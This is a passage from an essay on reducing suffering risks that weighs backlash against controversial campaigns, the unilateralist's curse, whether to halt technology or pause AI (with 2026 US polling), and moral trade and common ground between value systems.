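A later paper, *Elite-Led Mobilization and Gay Rights: Dispelling the Myth of Mass Opinion Backlash* (2021), argues that apparent public backlash against gay rights is more consistent with mobilisation by elites. If that is right, opposition can grow without any change in average opinion, because leaders organise people who already disapproved. A campaign could then poll well and still provoke a hostile law. Anyone trying to predict backlash should therefore ask which politicians, companies or religious leaders would gain by attacking the proposal.

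### How far the evidence applies to long-term causes

None of these studies involved s-risks. They covered a few countries and mostly well-known issues, and people could react quite differently to an unfamiliar cause. Most people have an opinion about gay marriage or climate change, and one more news story is unlikely to change it. Few have heard of s-risks, so a first impression could matter much more. In that respect, the experiments with invented groups may be a better guide than the field studies, even though they are less realistic.

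Another difference is that surveys measure the opinions of thousands of ordinary people, whereas much s-risk work depends on a few AI researchers, officials and donors. A campaign that offends a tenth of the public but none of the people who design AI systems might leave research on surrogate goals unharmed. A clumsy campaign that offends those designers could end the research even if no newspaper reports the campaign, and general polls would not reveal either effect.

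Some findings carry over better to suffering-focused ethics. In the protest experiments, people withdrew from groups they considered immoral, and this mechanism doesn't depend on the issue. The public could easily react the same way to suffering-focused ethics if they came to associate it with indifference to happiness or a wish for human extinction. The effect of a radical agenda in the experiments by Simpson and colleagues also suggests this could happen.

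The greatest uncertainty is how long backlash will last. Six months of hostility do little harm to a movement that has decades to recover. But if values or institutions become locked in during those six months, the hostility may last as long as the new order does. No existing study can measure this risk, because nobody has observed such a lock-in. The risk is a reason to be more careful about controversy when lock-in may be close, such as when governments are writing the first lasting rules for advanced AI.

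### The unilateralist's curse

Even if most groups are careful, one may not be. In PsyPost's *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff noted that a few dissidents can incite extreme actions in a movement that planned none. When outsiders cannot tell the groups apart, all of them may face backlash for what one did.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show why this can happen often even when everyone means well. Suppose several groups could each take an action that affects them all, and each acts if it judges the action to be good. The judgments contain random errors. If the action is in fact harmful, it takes only one group with a sufficiently optimistic error for the harm to occur. If each of N groups has an independent chance p of wrongly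 approving, the chance that at least one acts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If ten groups each have an independent 10% chance of misjudging an intervention, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With twenty groups it is 88%. This holds even if no group is reckless. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

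Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, which says that people in this situation should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They describe several ways to do this. Groups can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. They can require a larger margin of benefit when many others could take the same action, since the group that acts is likely to be the most optimistic. They can also vote. In the example with ten groups, the chance that six or more wrongly approve is about 0.015%, compared with 65% if any group can act alone. When a vote is impossible, a group can ask itself whether a majority would approve.

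Biologists managed such a pause in 1974, when a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. They kept to the agreement until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the work.

The figures of 65% and 0.015% are correct only if the groups make errors independently. Groups that read the same essays and hire from the same circle will tend to make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, either all ten approve or none does, and the chance of a harmful action is 10% with or without a vote. Asking people outside the circle is then more useful than counting votes within it.

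Requiring unanimity would create the opposite problem, because any one group could block a good action. If each of the ten groups independently had a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, there would be a 65% chance that at least one would block it. Bostrom and colleagues treat such vetoes as another form of the unilateralist's curse.

### The case for accepting controversy

A rule against provoking people would have forbidden many reforms that almost everyone now supports. In 1963, white clergymen in Alabama urged black people to stop marching and wait for the courts, and Martin Luther King replied with his *Letter from Birmingham Jail*. Bishin and colleagues see the same advice in the warnings that gay marriage would provoke a backlash. They found no evidence of that backlash, so waiting to prevent it would have prolonged an injustice needlessly, as far as they could measure. They conclude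 that public backlash is "not a valid reason to wait for your rights".

The principle of conformity has a similar problem. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points to people who did great good by acting against the consensus of their time, including Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. The essay argues that people already face strong pressure to conform from loyalty to friends, loss of funding and punishment for dissent, and that another rule against acting alone would slow progress further.

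Bostrom and colleagues concede that following their principle throughout history might have done more harm than good. They reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones, and that the case for the principle depends on how strong the pressure to conform already is. A commenter on the essay adds that the curse assumes everyone is aiming at the common good. The Pentagon Papers exposed the hopelessness of the Vietnam War, and most of the officials who could have leaked them had been involved in what they revealed, so the officials' silence was poor evidence that leaking was wrong. This excuse for ignoring one another is much weaker among groups that share the aim of reducing s-risks.

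Another comment on the essay recommends thinking independently but acting together, which suits the study of s-risks well. So little in the field is settled that it needs researchers to publish unpopular arguments, such as ones about bargaining between AI systems, which others can then correct. But if an organisation launches a public campaign based on such an argument, everyone else has to live with the consequences.

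Vinding also warns that people may provoke others to show their devotion to a cause, even when this doesn't help the cause, or cooperate too much because they want to fit in or fear confrontation. He does not think that cooperation requires anyone to stop defending the victims of extreme suffering.

The examples of past reforms are weaker evidence than they seem. Many reform leaders were seeking rights for themselves or people like them, and could keep organising after a setback. Animals and artificial minds may depend entirely on others, who might give up. The examples also come from reforms that people remember, so they omit campaigns that angered the public and achieved nothing.

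Baumann's exclusion of proposals likely to cause "great controversy or backlash" is too broad if controversy alone is enough to rule a proposal out. If the campaign in the worked example had a 30% chance of success and the same risk of backlash, it would avert 30 − 8 = 22 units in expectation. Excluding it because people would be angry would be a serious mistake.

### Separating controversy from disqualifying backlash

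A controversial intervention needs closer examination if it shows any of these signs:

- **It alienates people whose help it needs.** Waging Nonviolence (2022), in an article that defends disruptive protest, gives the example of Extinction Rebellion, a climate group that disrupted a train station in a mainly working-class area at rush hour. This probably hurt the group by making its members look like privileged outsiders. Opposition from people who would never have helped matters less.
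- **Opponents turn against the beings it is meant to protect.** A heated debate about how much a welfare law costs is tolerable. A movement that takes pleasure in cruelty to artificial minds because its enemies care about them is close to the danger Vinding describes.
- **One political side adopts opposition as part of its identity.** Later advocates will then face people who reject the idea because of who supports it, and polarisation may get worse.
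- **The hostility could become permanent.** Laws, treaties and constitutions can preserve it long after the public has calmed down, especially near a point of lock-in.
- **Other groups bear the cost and object.** If most people who share the aim and have studied the plan think it would do harm, the group proposing it is probably the optimistic exception.

The last two signs matter most. A group whose peers object should at least wait until it has answered them, and one that risks permanent hostility needs a far higher chance of success than the 5% in the example. The other signs often concern how a campaign is run, which its organisers can change. They can test a message on a few hundred people from each political side and talk privately with the officials or engineers they hope to persuade. Climate Matters' *Study of the month* advises movements to keep checking whether a tactic still has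 public support, and cites Last Generation, which renamed itself New Generation to break with its old image. If the hostility remains after organisers have softened the message and changed the tactics, people are objecting to the proposal itself, and its supporters should compare the likely harm from that hostility with what the proposal could achieve.

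## Why halting technological progress is excluded, and how far the exclusion reaches

Baumann's one example of a proposal he left out for fear of controversy or backlash was trying to stop technological progress altogether. He didn't elaborate there, but the choice needs defending because a halt would rank above everything on his list if importance were the only criterion. It is also unclear how far the exclusion extends. Since 2023, many people have called for slowing or pausing AI alone, which is a much narrower proposal than stopping all technological progress.

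### The case for a halt

Advanced technology is the first of the risk factors for s-risks. Without it, the suffering people cause stays on one planet. Baumann's (2017) introduction to s-risks supports part of this argument by pointing out that factory farming required only technological capacity and indifference, not malice. Someone who doubts that people will ever stop being indifferent might reasonably want to limit that capacity.

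Suppose the future holds 1,000 units of expected suffering if technology keeps advancing and 10 units if it stops now. A permanent halt would avert 990 units, so a campaign that raised the chance of a halt by one percentage point would avert 9.9 units, nearly as much as eliminating all the suffering that would remain after a halt.

Those remaining 10 units are a drawback of the halt. Factory farming would continue, as would hunger and parasites among wild animals, and people would give up tools that might help. Baumann mentions cultured meat, which could make animal farming obsolete, and more advanced technology that could reduce suffering in the wild. But if the gap between the two futures is anything like a hundredfold, this loss is far too small to refute the argument.

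Making a halt last is a bigger difficulty, as it is with any treaty. Even with a 99% chance of surviving each year, a worldwide halt would have only a 37% chance of lasting a century. A halt that ends only postpones the danger, unless people use the time to become wiser or better organised.

### The case against, premise by premise

Baumann briefly gives three of the reasons against trying to halt technological progress: nobody can realistically stop it, trying would mean a fight with those who want its benefits, and the attempt would provoke a backlash. Other writers add that a partial halt could put less careful actors in the lead. The worry that enforcing a halt would require a dangerous concentration of power comes from combining separate remarks by Baumann and Bostrom.

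Baumann wrote in 2017 that progress will probably continue unless humanity goes extinct or civilisation collapses. According to Rozas, he also said in his 2022 book that we cannot realistically halt it. The usual reason is competition. New technology brings profits to firms and military strength to states, so each would like the others to stop first. Suppose 20 states and firms could each keep a technology moving on their own, and each has an independent 95% chance of complying with a ban. The chance that all 20 comply is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. A ban on all progress would have to bind thousands of universities and companies. With 1,000 of them, even if each had an independent 99.9% chance of complying, the chance that all of them would is only 37%.

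*Democratising Risk*, a critique of existential risk research, says the field appears committed to technological determinism, roughly the belief that technology will advance whatever people decide. The criticism is fair when applied to anyone who calls restraint impossible without examining cases where people have managed it.

The premise about lost benefits is easier to defend. Baumann expected that trying to stop progress would lead to "zero-sum fights", in which one side can gain only what the other loses. *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) shows how much the other side has to lose. It examines technologies that could greatly improve human life but might also destroy civilisation. Baum put space colonisation among the technologies that do not pose this dilemma, because he saw major benefits and no significant risk of catastrophe. For him, the astronomical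 stakes are the great things humanity could achieve across the universe, and a halt would take nearly all of that away. But people like Baum could accept precautions as part of a bargain if, for example, a set of rules for settlers cut expected suffering by 80% and took away 2% of what they hope for.

Baumann does not explain how a backlash against a halt would lead to more suffering. A plausible inference is that the rest of his programme depends on engineers and officials, and few of them would welcome advice from a movement trying to end their work.

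A halt that only some countries or firms observe could be worse than none. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013) argues that if those chasing fast breakthroughs kept up their pace while the rest of society slowed down to think, careful people would be less likely to win the race. But the essay does not treat this as decisive, even in the case that worries people most, where the United States slows down and China does not. It suggests that Chinese control of the future could be slightly worse, since China cared less about animal welfare and had a more authoritarian government, but that the pace of the whole world probably matters far more. Most civilian technology crosses borders anyway, China might match American concern for animals within a few decades, and the United States tended to set the pace in military technology, so American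 restraint would ease the pressure on everyone else.

These judgements are more than ten years old, and the last one depends on the assumption that others follow America's lead. The disagreement is about how much safer a careless developer would become if a careful one withdrew. Suppose a careful developer's AI would have a 2% chance of causing an s-risk and a careless developer's a 4% chance, and each is equally likely to finish first. The overall risk is 3%. If the careful developer withdraws, it rises to 4%. But if the withdrawal also slows the race, and the careless developer uses the extra time to cut its own risk to 2.5%, the overall risk falls to 2.5%. Withdrawing therefore helps only if the careless developer cuts its risk by more than a quarter, to below 3%, and nobody knows whether that would happen.

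Enforcing a permanent halt is a separate worry, since someone would have to watch every laboratory that could restart the work. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn that contains a few black ones, which stand for technologies that make mass destruction far easier. He argues that a world in that position needs effective global governance and preventive policing to stop dangerous actors before they do harm. In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay on risk factors, Baumann thinks much of this analysis also applies to s-risks. But he warns in the 2021 overview that a stable global dictatorship may become possible. A body able to stop every researcher on Earth indefinitely would be very hard to remove if malevolent people took it over.

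If the halt held, even that regime could not settle space, and the harm it did would stay on Earth. The worst case is a regime that exempts itself, forbidding advanced technology to everyone who might resist while continuing to develop it in private.

### Restraint in history

The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research is the standard example of restraint that worked, but it was very limited. The scientists stopped for only months, and they always meant to start again.

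The ban on cloning people has lasted much longer. Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. In the same year UNESCO's member states declared that countries should not permit the reproductive cloning of human beings. Many countries outlawed it, and nobody has yet produced credible evidence of a cloned child. People gave up this one application, which promised little profit and no military advantage. They kept improving the technology behind it, and in 2018 a team in Shanghai reported the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method.

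Baum describes two cases that went the other way. In 1945, some of the physicists who had built the first atomic bomb worried that testing it might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought the chance exceptionally small, but wrote in their report that further work was "highly desirable". The test went ahead even though Germany had already surrendered and Japan was close to defeat. Governments have since tested more than 2,000 other bombs.

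Baum's other example, which was not driven by war, is the sending of messages to possible extraterrestrial civilisations. In 1974, the year of the DNA moratorium, astronomers at the Arecibo Observatory in Puerto Rico beamed a message towards a cluster of stars 25,000 light years away. Other groups have since sent messages to nearer stars. Nobody knew then, or knows now, whether contact with another civilisation would be good or disastrous for humanity. Baum mentions an argument that no one should send powerful signals until humanity understands the risks better, but notes that it is controversial. People sent these messages even though there was almost nothing to gain, because a single observatory can transmit without the rest of the world's consent.

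The best-known early attempt to restrain AI failed. In March 2023, 30,000 people, including the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, signed a letter asking laboratories to pause the training of AI systems, but the laboratories kept training them. *Debate series should we push for a pause on the development*, an announcement posted that year on a forum for effective altruists, called the letter unlikely to succeed, though it had drawn attention to slowing AI as a strategy.

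A handful of famous cases suggest, but cannot prove, that restraint holds when few people can break it, they would gain little by breaking it, others would notice, and the rule covers a single activity. A halt to all progress meets none of these conditions. An AI pause meets some of them, because only a few companies can train the largest models and the data centres they need are hard to hide. But a company or country that broke the pause might gain an enormous amount.

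### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

In response to dangerous technology, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing down those that increase it. According to the EA Forum's *Differential progress*, he offered it as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole. The general idea is very old. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, points to the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours, and also developed and spread knowledge of how to defend cities, hoping to make aggressive war impractical.

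Suppose that in 20 years people will be able to run detailed simulations of minds, and that in 30 years they will have a reliable test for whether a simulation can suffer. For ten years they could be running simulations without knowing whether those simulations were suffering. If there is a 1% chance each year that an industry grows up around suffering minds and becomes too entrenched to remove, the total risk over the ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. Developing the test five years earlier and the simulations five years later would close the gap without giving up either technology.

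Delaying the simulations requires agreement among everyone who could build them, whereas a single donor can pay for research to develop the test sooner, and few people have a reason to object. Speeding up the safer technology is therefore a more realistic aim for a small field.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay applies the idea to knowledge in general. It recommends advancing philosophical reflection, social science and institutions for cooperation ahead of technical power. If people in the Middle Ages had raced to the verge of building general AI, the essay argues, their beliefs and institutions would have improved quickly too, but they would have missed centuries of accumulated wisdom and made worse decisions about how to use AI.

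The essay tentatively concludes that faster technological progress is harmful overall, with plenty of exceptions, and names two fields that people should probably not accelerate. One is computer hardware, which could bring AI sooner, let more groups compete to build it and make progress more abrupt once somebody finds the right software. The other is artificial consciousness, because society may not yet be humane enough for it. The essay's hypothetical example is violent video games that companies advertise as having conscious enemies. Steve Grand, who has tried to create simple artificial creatures with an imagination, defended such work as a way to make people ask hard questions about what it means to be alive. The essay counters that philosophers already have enough technical work to discuss.

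Baumann himself raises a serious objection to relying on any of this for s-risks, in a note to his Center on Long-Term Risk essay. He writes that for extinction risks, the order in which technologies arrive matters most, whereas s-risks depend on what happens after civilisation has reached a steady state, when every possible technology exists. In the example, both the simulations and the test will eventually be available, whichever came first. If civilisation then lasts for a billion years, ten bad years near the beginning add almost nothing to the total suffering.

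Baumann is right about the suffering during those ten years. But the order can still matter if it affects which steady state follows. In the example, the 9.6% came from an industry that nobody could later remove. This implies that reordering is worth the effort mainly for technologies that could lock in values or power, though Baumann does not say so. He evidently did not consider his objection fatal. According to Rozas, he concluded in the 2022 book that people should try to keep technology from running ahead of ethical concern, with AI safety among the best ways to do so, and should prevent new technologies from causing political instability.

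### Whether the exclusion covers slowing or pausing AI

Taken literally, the 2021 exclusion applies only to stopping progress "altogether". A note to Baumann's 2017 introduction narrows it further, saying that people should at least not try to stop progress unilaterally, but that slower progress could conceivably be part of a political compromise. Neither text discusses a pause in AI development, but it seems fairly safe to infer that the exclusion leaves room for a slowdown negotiated by the main parties and counts against a small group trying to force one on everyone else.

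The table shows how much of the case against a halt carries over. The ratings are rough judgements and do not come from the authors named.

| Premise | Who states it | Against stopping all progress | Against a negotiated AI slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can make it happen | Baumann | Very strong | Moderate, since few companies train the largest models |
| Many people would lose its benefits | Baumann | Very strong | Moderate, since the benefits would come later but still come |
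| It would provoke a backlash | Baumann | Strong | Depends on how many others already support it |
| Less careful actors would take the lead | Center on Long-Term Risk | Strong if the halt is partial | Strong unless the main rivals take part |
| Enforcement would concentrate power | Inference from Baumann and Bostrom | Strong | Weaker, since inspectors could watch data centres instead of every laboratory |

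A slowdown can be compatible with all five premises and still be a poor choice. Vinding (2024), in *Thoughts on AI pause*, does not oppose campaigning for a pause and thinks people can reasonably conclude that it is worthwhile. But he doubts that it is among the best ways to reduce suffering. He thinks it seems more promising to work on worst-case AI safety or persuade people to give s-risks more priority. He is also highly uncertain whether any realistic pause would do good overall, and considers most advocates of a pause overconfident.

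Much of Vinding's doubt concerns the purpose of a pause, which its supporters mainly want as time to make sure that humans keep control of AI. He replies that a future under human control could also contain terrible suffering, and that it is unclear which kind of future is worse in this respect. He quotes Tomasik, who gives only a 52% probability that human-controlled AI would lead to less expected suffering than uncontrolled AI.

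Suppose human control has a 52% chance of averting 100 units of suffering and a 48% chance of adding 100 units. Its expected benefit is 52 − 48 = 4 units, so a pause that raised the chance of human control by ten percentage points would avert 0.4 units in expectation. Someone who put the probability that human control averts suffering at 90% would expect a benefit of 80 units from human control and 8 units from the same pause, which is 20 times as much. Two people who care equally about suffering and agree about how well a pause would work can therefore disagree about whether to campaign for one.

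The calculation leaves out any benefit of a pause other than human control. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay argues that AI systems built in a hurry are less likely to include safeguards against suffering simulations, and that a slower race gives the parties more time to find a compromise that benefits all of them. But a two-year pause would do little to reduce s-risks in these ways if no one used it to work on surrogate goals or on conflict between AI systems. The research Vinding prefers would therefore also make a pause more valuable, which is a reason to fund that research first.

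Waiting also has risks. The same essay concedes that conditions might get worse, for example if the United States and China entered another cold war and spent heavily on military research. If chip makers carried on during a pause in training, computing power would accumulate and progress could be very abrupt afterwards. A pause could also become an indefinite ban, and then the objections to a permanent halt would apply again.

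Recent proposals on AI and suffering mostly call for measures other than halting technological progress. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* asks policymakers and developers to assess how AI systems affect suffering, keep AI under responsible human control and cooperate internationally. *The case for suffering focused AI governance* sets priorities by importance, tractability and neglectedness, and its examples of promising measures include monitoring AI systems and restricting how people may use them.

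### Support for slowing AI at the end of 2026

The pace of AI became a mainstream political issue in the United States during 2026. The letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July. In September Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps short of a halt: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperating globally.

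Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that President Donald Trump has resisted slowing AI development because he is concerned that China would gain an advantage. He has also called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, and said that technology leaders who met him at the White House had signed a "constitution" to police themselves.

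In the poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control and protecting workers, a finding also reported in the pollster's summary, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). In a separate poll covered by The Pulse of NH, 57% called AI bad for society and 33% saw a high risk that it would lead to human extinction.

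In November the Democrats won a sweeping victory in the midterm elections. Investors took this as a threat to the AI industry, and shares in the chip maker Nvidia fell by 9.3% in a day, according to NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?*. A bill that Congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced in June would pause construction of new data centres until laws protect the public from AI's dangers, but it had not got out of committee. One banker told NDTV that he did not expect limits on data centres to hold back the most advanced AI soon, because the centres companies are already building should support development through 2028. The new Congress does not meet until January 2027, and Trump can still veto its bills.

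This support most weakens the premise about backlash. Someone who asks for slower AI now agrees with nearly two thirds of US adults and the heads of some leading AI companies, so the request is unlikely to discredit anyone. The support also weakens the claim that most people would see a slowdown as a loss. But it does not extend to stopping technology altogether. People who find the pace too fast have not asked for progress to stop, and about half of those polled considered it highly important for the government to promote technological innovation.

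American opinion does not bind developers in other countries, so the risk that a pause would leave less careful actors in the lead is as large as before. Tomasik's 52% estimate also stays the same, because popularity does not make a pause more likely to lead to a future with less suffering. Slowing AI is also less neglected than it was, and so many people already want it that one more campaigner adds little. People concerned with s-risks may be able to add more by influencing how a slowdown is used, for instance by asking companies to spend part of the time on safeguards against threats and suffering simulations, which voters worried about jobs will not ask for.

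Slowing AI could also become a partisan issue. People in both parties worry about the speed of AI, but 63% of Democrats call AI bad for society, compared with 47% of Republicans. If only one party took up the cause, the fight over it would add to polarisation.

### Why s-risk authors also reject raising extinction risk

Writers on s-risks reject any attempt to make human extinction more likely, including those who doubt that preventing it does good on balance. Extinction would end technological progress more thoroughly than any treaty could, and critics of suffering-focused ethics sometimes suggest that its supporters should therefore welcome extinction.

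One reason is cooperation with other value systems, almost all of which count extinction as a catastrophe. Trying to cause it would be the most hostile act imaginable towards the people who hold those values. It would also disgrace the cause of reducing suffering, perhaps permanently, so it would be counterproductive even for someone who thought extinction a good outcome. Another reason is moral uncertainty, since people who prioritize suffering might be mistaken and extinction would leave no one to correct the mistake. Ordinary morality also forbids killing.

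Such an attempt would also probably cause some other catastrophe instead. A disaster that threatened everyone could easily leave survivors, who would then rebuild with weaker institutions, more violent conflict and less concern for outsiders, all of which make s-risks worse.

People who refuse to raise the risk of extinction need not work to lower it. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay gives the example of disaster shelters, from which survivors could rebuild civilisation. It suggests that people focused on suffering would probably oppose these, because shelters make space settlement more likely without making the settlers more humane. But it also illustrates how badly such opposition could go. Suppose shelters have ten supporters for every opponent, and each opponent cancels out the efforts of one supporter. With 10 supporters and 1 opponent, the net effort in favour is 9. If education then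 makes both groups a hundred times larger, the net effort in favour rises to 900, so the opponents lose by more despite having gained allies. They would probably do better to leave the shelters alone and ask the supporters for precautions against suffering in return.

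## Finding interventions that other value systems can support

People who want to reduce s-risks could make many bargains with other groups, like the one over disaster shelters. They can also look for projects that those groups already favour. An intervention is in the *common ground* of several value systems if it is an improvement by the standards of each.

There are four separate arguments for seeking interventions that other value systems can support. Groups that oppose each other waste money, groups that merely want different things can trade, people may be wrong about what matters, and nobody can reach a very large goal alone. These arguments do not all lead to the same advice. For instance, the argument about waste applies only to people who have an opponent, whereas the one about being wrong applies even to someone who has nobody to bargain with.

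### Efforts that cancel out

DiGiovanni illustrates the waste with an example he calls simplistic. One group lobbies governments against space exploration to reduce incidental s-risks, while another lobbies for it because it wants to build an advanced civilisation across the galaxy. To the extent that the campaigns cancel out, both groups waste their money.

Suppose each group has $1 million. If only one group lobbies, it gains 10 units by its own standards and the other loses 10. If both lobby, policy stays the same, but they become more hostile to each other and each loses 2 units. They could instead pay for work on safety rules for settlers, where each million is worth 4 units to each group.

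| Opponents of exploration | Supporters of exploration | Value to opponents | Value to supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby | Lobby | −2 | −2 |
| Lobby | Fund the rules | 14 | −6 |
| Fund the rules | Lobby | −6 | 14 |
| Fund the rules | Fund the rules | 8 | 8 |

Each group is 10 units better off if both fund the rules than if both lobby. But each is tempted to lobby whatever it expects the other to do, since lobbying gets it 14 rather than 8 if the other funds the rules, and −2 rather than −6 if the other lobbies. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the two groups choose separately, both will probably lobby.

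To sustain the agreement, each group could put down a deposit that it forfeits if it lobbies. If the deposit is worth more than 6 units to the group, funding the rules becomes its better choice whatever the other group does. Repetition can also help if both groups return to lobbying permanently once either breaks the agreement. Keeping the agreement is then worthwhile if, after each round, there is at least a 37.5% chance of another.

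In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) describes a simpler deal between two colleagues. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity that defends gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one that campaigns for gun control. Both also think well of Oxfam, so they agree to give it the whole $2,000 instead. The deal can work even if each believes their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. In that case, Rebecca thinks the two original donations together would do as much for her cause as $500 given to her charity alone. She should accept if a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to her charity.

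Promoting values can set off the same kind of contest. DiGiovanni warns that promoting suffering-focused views may prompt others to promote rival views. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, thinks this depends on the method. People who enjoy open debate gain from a good argument even when it changes their minds, but few want campaigners to win them over with deceptive images or smears. Advocates can therefore avoid some of the waste by using methods their opponents would also welcome.

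### Trade between value systems

Two sides can also gain from an agreement because they care about different parts of what they are fighting over. Tomasik imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to reduce suffering in the wild even if most habitats disappear. They are racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, and each has a 50% chance of winning. If each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

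But the ecologists may care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of termites. The welfarists could offer to remove 60% of the wild animals that suffer, choosing those the ecologists value least, and to keep some of every species. If both sides consider this 60% as good as complete victory, each gets 60 for certain instead of 50 in expectation. In Vinding's more optimistic example, a compromise lets both sides achieve 80% of their aims.

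Ord calls such deals *moral trade*, which he defines as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In another of his examples, Victoria cares mainly about animals and Paul about global poverty. Paul becomes a vegetarian, and in return Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Neither would have done this without the deal, and each thinks the world is better for it.

S-risks look well suited to moral trade because people who want to reduce suffering and people with other goals often want different things from the same resources. Tomasik points out that people who want to reduce suffering are not trying to fill the universe with anything. Many others would be content with a small share of it. Suppose an egoist wants only one immortal copy of herself, which needs a millionth of the available resources, and she has a 1% chance of winning control of everything. A guaranteed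 millionth would raise her chance of getting what she wants to nearly 100%. In return, she could promise a great deal, including strict rules against cruelty on any resources she won.

A compromise can also restrict a harmful practice without ending it. Tomasik imagines a company whose very effective algorithm for training robots makes them suffer. After a long fight in the legislature, the company is allowed to use the algorithm only when it convinces an ethics committee that there is a clear need. This prevents much of the suffering and lets the company keep the uses it values most.

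### Uncertainty about values

A person who isn't sure which values are right has a reason to favour interventions that other views also support, even if nobody offers a trade. Suppose someone gives a suffering-focused view a 60% chance of being right and an upside-focused view 40%. One project is worth 10 units on the first view and −12 on the second, a weighted average of 6 − 4.8 = 1.2. Another is worth 6 and 5, a weighted average of 3.6 + 2 = 5.6. The second project has a much higher average, although the first is better on the view this person considers more likely.

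The result depends on treating a unit on one view as equal to a unit on the other. If the upside-focused units counted for only a tenth as much, the averages would be 5.5 and 3.8, and the first project would rank higher. Philosophers disagree about how to make such comparisons, or whether they make sense. The argument works best for projects that are good on every plausible view, because they remain good however the units are weighted. DiGiovanni thinks the argument arguably favours improving the quality of future lives over increasing their number.

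Ord notes that people making a trade can each refuse any deal that leaves them worse off, by their own standards, than no deal. By contrast, a person who is unsure which of several views is right can be justified in supporting a project that is wrong according to one of them, if that view seems unlikely enough.

### The need for allies

Even people who are certain of their values need help with a goal as large as preventing s-risks. Vinding argues that most people would give at least weak support to preventing intense suffering if it required little sacrifice from them. Together, this weak support could exceed the work of everyone who makes suffering their priority. For example, a million people who each contribute 1% as much as a full-time specialist would do 100 times as much work as a hundred specialists.

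Weak support for an intervention is of little use unless people coordinate. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* is about things that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming, but value less per dollar than spending on themselves. Suppose 1,000 people each value a dollar spent on ending factory farming as much as one cent spent on themselves. None of them will give a dollar alone, but if all 1,000 agree to give one, each gives up $1 for something they value at $10. Forethought tentatively concludes that it would be good to spread power fairly widely and to get better at paying for such things together.

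Vinding adds that people consider how joining a group will make them look, so they are more willing to join a friendly movement than a hostile one. Ajantaival says that reducing s-risks would be difficult if others mostly saw it as taking resources from important problems.

### What longtermists already agree on

Much of the tension between people focused on s-risks and other longtermists concerns the value of preventing extinction. Baumann (2020), in *Common ground for longtermists*, sets that dispute aside and asks what both sides want if civilisation survives. He lists four areas:

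- **Better values.** Both sides want people to be impartially altruistic and to care about all sentient beings, including those who will live in the future.
- **Compromise instead of conflict.** A war between great powers would make both s-risks and extinction more likely.
- **Foresight and prudence.** Both sides want careful moral reflection to guide the future, not blind economic competition. Safety work on advanced AI is his main example. He also mentions technology for settling space, since some people think that rushing into space could increase both extinction risks and s-risks.
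- **Better politics.** A permanent totalitarian regime would be terrible on either view, especially under a malevolent leader.

Preventing extinction is not on the list because some suffering-focused views do not count it as an improvement. Baumann stresses that working to prevent extinction is not uncooperative, and that some of this work may also reduce suffering, for example if efforts to avoid nuclear war make world politics more stable. Writers on s-risks refuse to increase the risk of extinction, which keeps this disagreement from becoming a conflict.

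His list describes common ground among longtermists, who are a small group. He says that concern for all sentient beings is uncommon in wider society. A campaign for the rights of artificial minds might therefore please nearly every longtermist and antagonise most other people. Common ground depends on whose views one counts, so advocates of an intervention should name the groups they expect to support it.

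Ajantaival looks for common ground by pursuing *positive proxies*. A proxy is a goal that stands in for one that is harder to measure or work towards directly. A risk factor for s-risks, such as polarisation, is a negative proxy because less of it is better. He recommends turning such factors into protective ones that people can build up. His list includes inclusive moral concern, cooperative norms around new technologies, institutions that are better at finding out what is true, and ways to correct incentives to ignore harm.

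He wants these proxies to motivate people more than the abstract and endless task of lowering a probability does. They should also help people with different aims to coordinate and allow people to measure progress, which nobody can do for s-risks directly.

Ajantaival also warns against pursuing a proxy so hard that it no longer serves the real goal. If diplomats judged cooperation by the number of treaties signed, they could raise the number with treaties that bind nobody. Inclusive moral concern has a similar problem, since moral circle expansion can backfire. He says there is no clear consensus on the best proxies, and he does not rank those he lists. Almost everyone can support "cooperative norms" in general terms, but some would object once they learned who must give up what. The wording of a proxy can attract allies, but people need a more concrete proposal to choose an intervention.

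### The communication guidelines of 2019

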